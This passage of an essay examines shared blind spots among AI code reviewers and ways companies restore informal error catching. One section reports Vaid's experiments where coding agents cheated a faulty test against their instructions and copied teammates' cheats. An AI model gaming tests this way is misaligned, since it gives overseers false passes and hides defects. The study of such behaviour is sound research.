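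The classic test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write a small anti-missile program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more. Six programs never failed, and all but four were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 127 tests.

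About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases. More than one forgot, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may remove unusual mistakes but leave common misconceptions. If so, the errors that reach a late check are the ones the check's author is most likely to make too.

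The programs were short, and most of the students had little work experience. The experiment also tested people who wrote code rather than people who checked it, though a reviewer who forgot the 180-degree case would presumably approve code that omitted it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with agents, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these then failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the agents had made the same geometry mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

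Changing the programming language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least one test, 81 failed exactly the same tests.

Redundancy still helped, reducing average failures from 387 tests for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. Voting mostly removed the unusual errors of individual programs, so the worst group failed 419 tests, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. Some failures remained because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make.

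### How alike different models are

Buying a coding agent from one developer and its reviewer from another may not prevent shared blind spots. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

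Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Kim and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Goel and others, that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This similarity could weaken AI review as models improve, although better models also make fewer mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also had models mark each other's answers. The markers accepted wrong answers that they would also have given, so they overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

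Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would also agree more often than random guessers. Few studies compare models with people directly. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a study of writing software tests in which models' errors clustered tightly while people's were widely spread. Both comparisons suggest that a second person adds more variety than a second model, but neither measured code review.

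Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models and found that all of them were wrong on the same 5.2% of problems. The overlap between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% is imprecise because it comes from just 17 problems, but every model in the pool also failed the same 7.9% of programming tasks. A company that measures overlap two reviewers at a time may therefore overestimate how many errors a large panel will catch.

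Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much such overlap reduces the benefit of combining programs. They had twelve models, mostly small or old, write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, or 24% if all five programs came from the same model. Failures overlapped most on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed value, and rewording the prompt barely helped.

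A majority vote can overrule a reviewer who is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model. Code review doesn't need a vote, because one justified objection is enough to stop a change. Monperrus proposes using several different models and approving a change only if all of them agree, so that a lone dissenter can't be outvoted. This causes more false alarms, since any reviewer can raise one.

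### Second reviewers and tests

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. Reviewers checked 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of that model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did about as well as the mixed pair, so that model may have been the better reviewer. The study is small, and Song could not verify some of the session records.

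Reviewers can also add errors, which the formula leaves out. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and correct each other's solutions to 116 programming problems. Claude's review raised the share of GPT-5.5's solutions that passed from 71.6% to 89.7%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke 13, lowering the share that passed from 91.4% to 82.8%. When Claude reviewed its own solutions, it fixed three and broke three. The reviewers couldn't run the code and had to return a finished program. A reviewer that only comments, or that runs the tests before changing anything, would probably do less harm.

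Tests are a separate formal check only if their author doesn't copy the code's mistakes. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) found that tests a model wrote after producing faulty code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without the code. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models given faulty code wrote more tests that accepted the bug as correct (3.8%) than tests that exposed it (3.0%). A company can reduce this problem by asking for the tests before the code, though that wouldn't reveal the slow bank.

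*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) provides the closest real counterpart to the outside-knowledge half of the second example. It covers files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about changes to these files, often that something was missing, untrue or out of date. The best of three AI reviewers raised 3.9% of those concerns, and all three together raised 6.9%.

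By contrast, the best agent in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues found most of the bugs that human reviewers had caught in ordinary code. The gap may be partly because instruction files have no single correct version, so two good reviewers could raise different concerns. The AI reviewers may also have raised valid points that people missed. Still, adding a third AI reviewer is a poor way to find out whether an instruction is out of date.

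### Cheating that spreads between agents

The formula treats the number of defects written as fixed before the checks begin. But if agents can see each other's work, one bad solution can lead to more. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that rejected correct code. An agent could pass only by cheating, which meant writing code that gave the answer the faulty test expected, and its instructions forbade this. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test.

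Among agents running one model, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models were less susceptible. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Cheating also spread when no submission was labelled as accepted. Vaid connected agents in networks of 256 and planted one cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

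Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw them then cheated. The reviewer would presumably reject most of the copies too, so few would become escaped defects. An automated test that accepts the first cheat is worse, because agents take this as permission and the same test will accept their copies.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that code could pass only by cheating, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in companies.

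Human teams pass on bad habits too. In *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt*, Levén, Broman and colleagues (2022) asked 29 developers to extend small systems, half of which the researchers had filled with poor code. In those systems, developers more often rewrote existing code instead of reusing it, and more often chose uninformative names. These habits are milder than breaking an explicit rule, and nobody has run Vaid's experiment on people, so it is unclear whether bad habits spread faster among agents.

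Contact between agents can also stop cheating from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat about the faulty test and the rule, only 12 cheated, and after a second warning only 2 did. The warnings resembled a colleague speaking up, but they were part of the experiment. They were also far less effective when the record already showed the cheat as accepted: 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

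## Putting lost checks back and measuring the effect

At least one large company has tried to bring experienced people back after automating their checks, though it makes cars and not payment software.

### Ford's veteran engineers

According to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, Ford's chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, told reporters in June 2026 that the company had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could feed its design requirements to AI and get a high-quality product. Over three years, Ford hired 350 veteran engineers, many of them former employees. These "gray beards" run mandatory meetings about quality problems and have reprogrammed the AI tools.

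Poor quality was costing Ford $4.8 billion a year in recalls by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*. CarBuzz's *Ford Discovered An Upside to Recalling 13 Million Vehicles Last Year* (2026) reports that Ford issued more than 150 recalls in 2025, covering about 13 million vehicles. Then in June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of new cars, up from tenth a year earlier. Galhotra said the veterans were "at the heart" of the turnaround.

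The veterans may well have been responsible for Ford's quality improvement, but the company changed a lot of other things too. Ford (2026) describes roughly 300 veterans who run weekly design reviews and have no daily production duties. It also replaced about two-thirds of the senior leaders in its industrial operations, merged engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality into one organisation, and brought suppliers in earlier. Ford expanded automation as well. It now runs software through hundreds of thousands of automated scenarios before putting it in a vehicle, and uses more than 1,000 cameras with AI to inspect parts in 33 plants. Infotainment improved most, which Ford attributes to better software, so automated testing may account for much of the improvement.

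The survey is also a loose measure of engineering errors. JD Power (2026) counts the problems that owners report in the first 90 days, including designs they find annoying. Cupholders contributed most to the industry's improvement that year. Ford went from 193 problems per 100 vehicles to 152 while the industry average fell from 192 to 175, so Ford improved by 24 more than the average. It is still the most recalled carmaker in America. Galhotra calls recalls a lagging indicator, which is reasonable because many involve vehicles designed before the veterans arrived.

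Ford's weekly reviews are formal checks, because the company requires them. They let people with tacit knowledge hear about a design before anyone builds it. A software company could do the same by freeing its team historians from delivery work and having them go through planned changes each week. The colleague who remembers the slow bank would then hear about the 5-second timeout without a chance meeting at lunch. But agents can produce hundreds of changes a week, so somebody would have to choose which ones the historians see.

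### Written reasons and compulsory questions

The simplest replacement for a question to a colleague is a written answer, such as a comment about the slow bank beside the 30.

*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* goes further and proposes that the team keep a specification under version control, from which agents derive the code, tests and documentation. Without a specification, a team can often answer "why is this code here?" only by reconstructing an unsaved conversation with an AI, and a developer who leaves takes that context with them. The proposal is based mostly on practitioners' reports. According to the paper, no known peer-reviewed study has measured the effects of the practice.

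Somebody has to write these reasons and keep them current. If the slow bank speeds up and nobody updates the comment, agents may protect the 30-second limit for years. People also write down only the reasons they think are worth recording, and nobody thought the one about the slow bank was. An easy improvement would be to record reasons when they come up. After a colleague answers a question in chat, an agent could draft a code comment and ask the colleague to confirm it.

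A team can also require agents to ask a person before making certain changes. The rule shouldn't depend on the agent's own uncertainty, because agents seldom ask when they are missing a constraint. It could instead apply whenever an agent changes a number in payment code and the reason for that number isn't recorded. The question should go to a colleague rather than the person who set the task, who would just confirm the new number. Unlike a written comment, the question also tells the colleague what is about to change.

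These questions interrupt people. If agents raised 200 a week and each took three minutes to answer, colleagues would spend ten hours a week on them. If this check fails, it will probably be because people start saying yes without thinking, as many developers already do when agents ask permission to run a command.

### Reviewers with different information

Handoffs catch errors partly because the receiver knows things the sender doesn't. Companies can try to recreate this by using a different model for review, but models from different companies still miss many of the same errors. Giving the reviewer different information would probably help more. For example, a reviewing agent that had to read a year of payment logs before judging a change to payment code would have a fair chance of finding the slow bank, whichever company trained it.

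There is little evidence that giving reviewing agents extra information helps. In the code review benchmark by Yang and colleagues, every agent started from the same code and description, so the results don't measure the effect of adding more. Providing extra information also takes work, because someone has to decide which records are relevant to which code and whether an agent may see them. If the team lets the reviewing agent choose which records to read, the agent may never open the logs.

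Human reviewers bring different information too, but they can't read everything. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) proposes that banks and other regulated companies sort agents' tasks by risk. The risk depends on whether a regulator requires human oversight of the function, how directly the code affects customers, whether the company can undo a release without harming them, and how sensitive the data is.

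| Tier | Tasks it covers | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functions for which the regulator requires human oversight | Approve the approach before the agent writes code, then approve the release | Changing the threshold for approving credit |
| 2 | Direct effects on customers, or indirect effects that involve personal data or can't be undone | Approve the release | Updating the transfer screen in a banking app |
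| 3 | Everything else | Step in if monitoring finds a problem after release | Adding a field to an internal log |

The sorting program assigns Tier 1 to any task that the other rules haven't placed and that it isn't confident about. It also checks what the code is connected to. The timeout might look like an internal technical setting, which would put it in Tier 3, but a link to a regulated function such as approving transfers would move it up to Tier 1 or 2. A person would then look at the edit, but would still approve it unless they knew about the slow bank or asked someone who did.

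Kang estimates that tiered review would preserve 84% to 97% of the speed of coding with agents. The estimate comes from a model of the process, and nobody has measured it in a real company. Kang also warns that the system can fail if the program is confidently wrong about a task, the list of regulated functions goes out of date, or tired reviewers approve everything. For tired reviewers, Kang suggests tracking how long they spend and how often they change anything.

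The rule for relaxing review looks too weak. A type of task can move down a tier after 20 clean releases in a row, provided reviewers reject fewer than 5% of the changes and compliance staff agree. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 3.68% of changes made by agents needed a fix. At that rate, with one change per release, there would be a 47% chance of 20 clean releases in a row. Reviewers who approved everything unread would meet the 5% condition.

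### A channel for anomalies

A team can give agents a separate place to note anything odd outside their task and make a named person responsible for reading it. The playtesting agents described earlier had a tool like this.

Reading the notes takes time. At the 12% false alert rate in Shin's radiology experiment, a team that merged 500 changes a week would get about 60 false alerts, though the rate for code may be quite different. At five minutes each, someone would spend five hours a week dismissing them and would probably read the later ones less carefully.

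Alerts may be easier to act on when they reach someone who can fix the problem right away. When Ford's camera system finds a loose hose or electrical connection, it alerts the operator on the line, who can fix the part before it moves on. A note that reaches an engineer three days after an agent wrote it is much easier to ignore. Ford's manufacturing chief also wants plants clean enough to eat off the floor, partly because people can then see immediately when something is out of place. Software teams could similarly clear harmless warnings from their logs so that new ones stand out.

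The channel doesn't help with signs that agents never see, such as slow confirmations in payment logs they have no reason to open. The team would have to schedule a separate agent to read those logs.

### A healthcare platform that agents wrote

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes someone who had to rely on checks like these because she couldn't review the code herself. She had no training in software engineering but used coding agents to build and run a healthcare practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and help with note-taking. The researchers interviewed her twice in the summer of 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records.

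She approved the approach before an agent built anything, tried each change on a private copy of the platform, and decided what went live. Between these steps, automated tests and a separate agent that hadn't seen the original conversation checked the code. She also approved the lessons that agents carried into later sessions through a written rulebook. The agents had no access to the live data. For difficult decisions, she could put the same question to models from several companies, which answered without seeing each other's replies.

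Many of the checks grew out of failures. After confirming a problem, she had an agent fix it, look for similar problems, and add a test or a lesson where one seemed useful. She also recreated failures to see whether the new tests would detect them, explaining, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The researchers later compared her checks with four published sets of security risks and requirements that nobody had consulted while building the checks. The checks covered 69 of the 84 items, but the models had probably read those publications in training, which makes the result less impressive. The result also doesn't show that the platform was secure.

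The checks failed most clearly in places she couldn't inspect:

- Several backup monitors confirmed that steps in the process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total.
- A monitor mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

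An experienced engineer who had once tried to restore an empty backup might have asked what the first monitors measured. Nobody on this project had that experience, and the agents that reviewed the code came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote it. Checks added after failures also come too late to prevent the first one, so this workflow would have added a test for the slow bank only after customers had paid twice.

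Ferris and Bonilla didn't count defects or compare the platform with a similar one, so the case can't show how well the workflow worked overall. It does suggest questions other teams can ask about an automated check, such as whether it tests the outcome that matters, whether it actually ran, and what it can do if it is wrong.

### Outside assessors at AI companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders work inside their companies to assess the risks of their models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access". The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as its own staff do. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and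 Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can require some redactions, however, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), which also reports that the team uses company equipment and office space.

According to the first report from this arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked Anthropic in December for a confidential full copy of the report on behalf of a House of Commons committee, after the company had declined to provide one.

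OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Depending on what each evaluation needs, the company offers them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and discussions with the staff responsible (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work and says the access isn't comparable to an employee's.

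Neither company presents its programme as a way to restore informal error catching. The idea that access like an employee's would restore some of it is an inference from how such catching works. Someone who sits among the staff and reads their messages might notice that two teams describe the same safeguard differently, or ask a naive question that exposes a gap. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related argument that many risks depend on the procedures and norms around a model, which tests of the finished model can't reveal. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots: "They tell you what you're missing."

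If the inference is right, OpenAI's rules remove much of the benefit. Von Arx said none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a vague doubt about a colleague's work may not want to raise it that way. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though a casual remark can still help it decide where to look. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

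Even at Anthropic, METR used few people and held few interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen staff interviews. By comparison, developers in the Microsoft survey averaged about eight unplanned meetings with teammates every week. METR's staff presumably had casual conversations too, but a few visitors assessing AI risks are unlikely to hear about a payment timeout.

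### Measuring the loss in one team

A team that wants to know how much informal error catching it loses to automation should start measuring before it introduces agents. For example, developers could answer a short question every Friday for ten weeks about whether a conversation, a handoff or something they noticed had stopped an error. They would also judge whether a test or review would have found the error anyway. Suppose 20 developers report 30 catches and think the formal checks would have missed six. If automation ended all of this informal catching, about six more errors would get through every ten weeks, rather than 30. The developers' judgements will often be wrong, so a second person should check a sample.

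The team, or preferably a company with many teams, could then stagger the rollout. If twelve teams switch to agents in a random order, three each quarter, the teams still waiting can be compared with those that have switched. Company-wide changes, such as a busy season or a new testing tool, should affect both groups. The company would keep the Friday survey going and count escaped defects for at least a year. The comparison would still be imperfect. Developers talk to people in other teams, so a team that hasn't switched may also get fewer useful questions.

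Planting known faults gives quicker results. The healthcare platform's operator did this with her tests, and a company could do it with its whole process. The log of informal catches is a good source of realistic faults. For example, someone could rebuild the 5-second timeout as a proposed change, send it to a team that hasn't heard the story, and see whether anyone objects. A safeguard would have to stop the change from going live.

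The log contains only faults that people caught, so the old way of working has a perfect score on them. If teams with agents catch only 60%, that doesn't show they have got worse. To make the comparison fair, teams still waiting to switch should receive the same faults in the same weeks. Developers should also be told in general terms that the company plants faults, or they may feel tricked when they find out.

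### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Planted faults show how well a process catches the kinds of errors somebody thought to plant. To estimate how many real errors remain, a team can have two reviewers examine the same code separately, then check how many errors appear on both lists. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking the fish from one catch, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in the next.

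Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 defects, the second finds 24, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If they found 40% of all the defects, their 24 implies a total of:

30 × 24 ÷ 12 = 60

Together the two found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different defects, so about 18 remain. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard 95% range for the total is about 42 to 75, so anywhere from almost none to 33 could remain.

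The method assumes that a defect one reviewer finds is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, both tend to find the obvious defects, so their lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. The underestimate is worse when there are defects that neither can see. Suppose the code also contains 40 defects like the 5-second timeout, which neither reviewer could recognise without outside knowledge. The two would still find 30 and 24 defects, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 60. The real total would be 100, and 58 defects would remain unfound rather than 18.

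More reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't find these defects. Someone who knows the banks might find a few, which would suggest that the first estimate was too low.

The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer looks only for security flaws and the other only for wrong calculations, their lists will hardly overlap, even if together they find almost every defect. False alarms also raise the estimate. If six of the first reviewer's 30 findings weren't real defects and the second reviewer reported none of them, the estimate should have been 48. A person and an agent can serve as the two reviewers, but the person mustn't see the agent's comments first, since any finding they copy would count as an overlap.

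This method misses most informal catches. When a colleague talks a developer out of the 5-second timeout, the developer never writes that code, so neither reviewer can examine it.

### What recording can spoil

Logging informal catches can discourage them, because each entry records a mistake that somebody nearly made. If a manager can see who it was, developers may stop mentioning their half-formed plans, and their colleagues will catch fewer mistakes. Anonymous entries help, although in a team of five everyone may still know who an entry is about.

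Rewarding people for catching errors causes a different problem. Ford says it recognises teams when they prevent issues from reaching customers, which is sensible, but a software team with the same incentive might report trivial corrections as serious failures it had prevented. Ford's supply chain chief, Liz Door, acknowledges the danger of celebrating "heroes fixing problems" when the aim is to have no defects.

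The survey might also make people talk more. A developer who expects a question on Friday about useful conversations may start a few extra ones on Thursday, which would inflate the count before automation and make the later loss look larger than it was. The company could reduce this effect by asking only in a few randomly chosen weeks, or by asking about the past week without warning. It should also decide in advance when to end the survey, because one that continues indefinitely can easily become a requirement to report one catch a week, and developers will then report one whether or not it happened.
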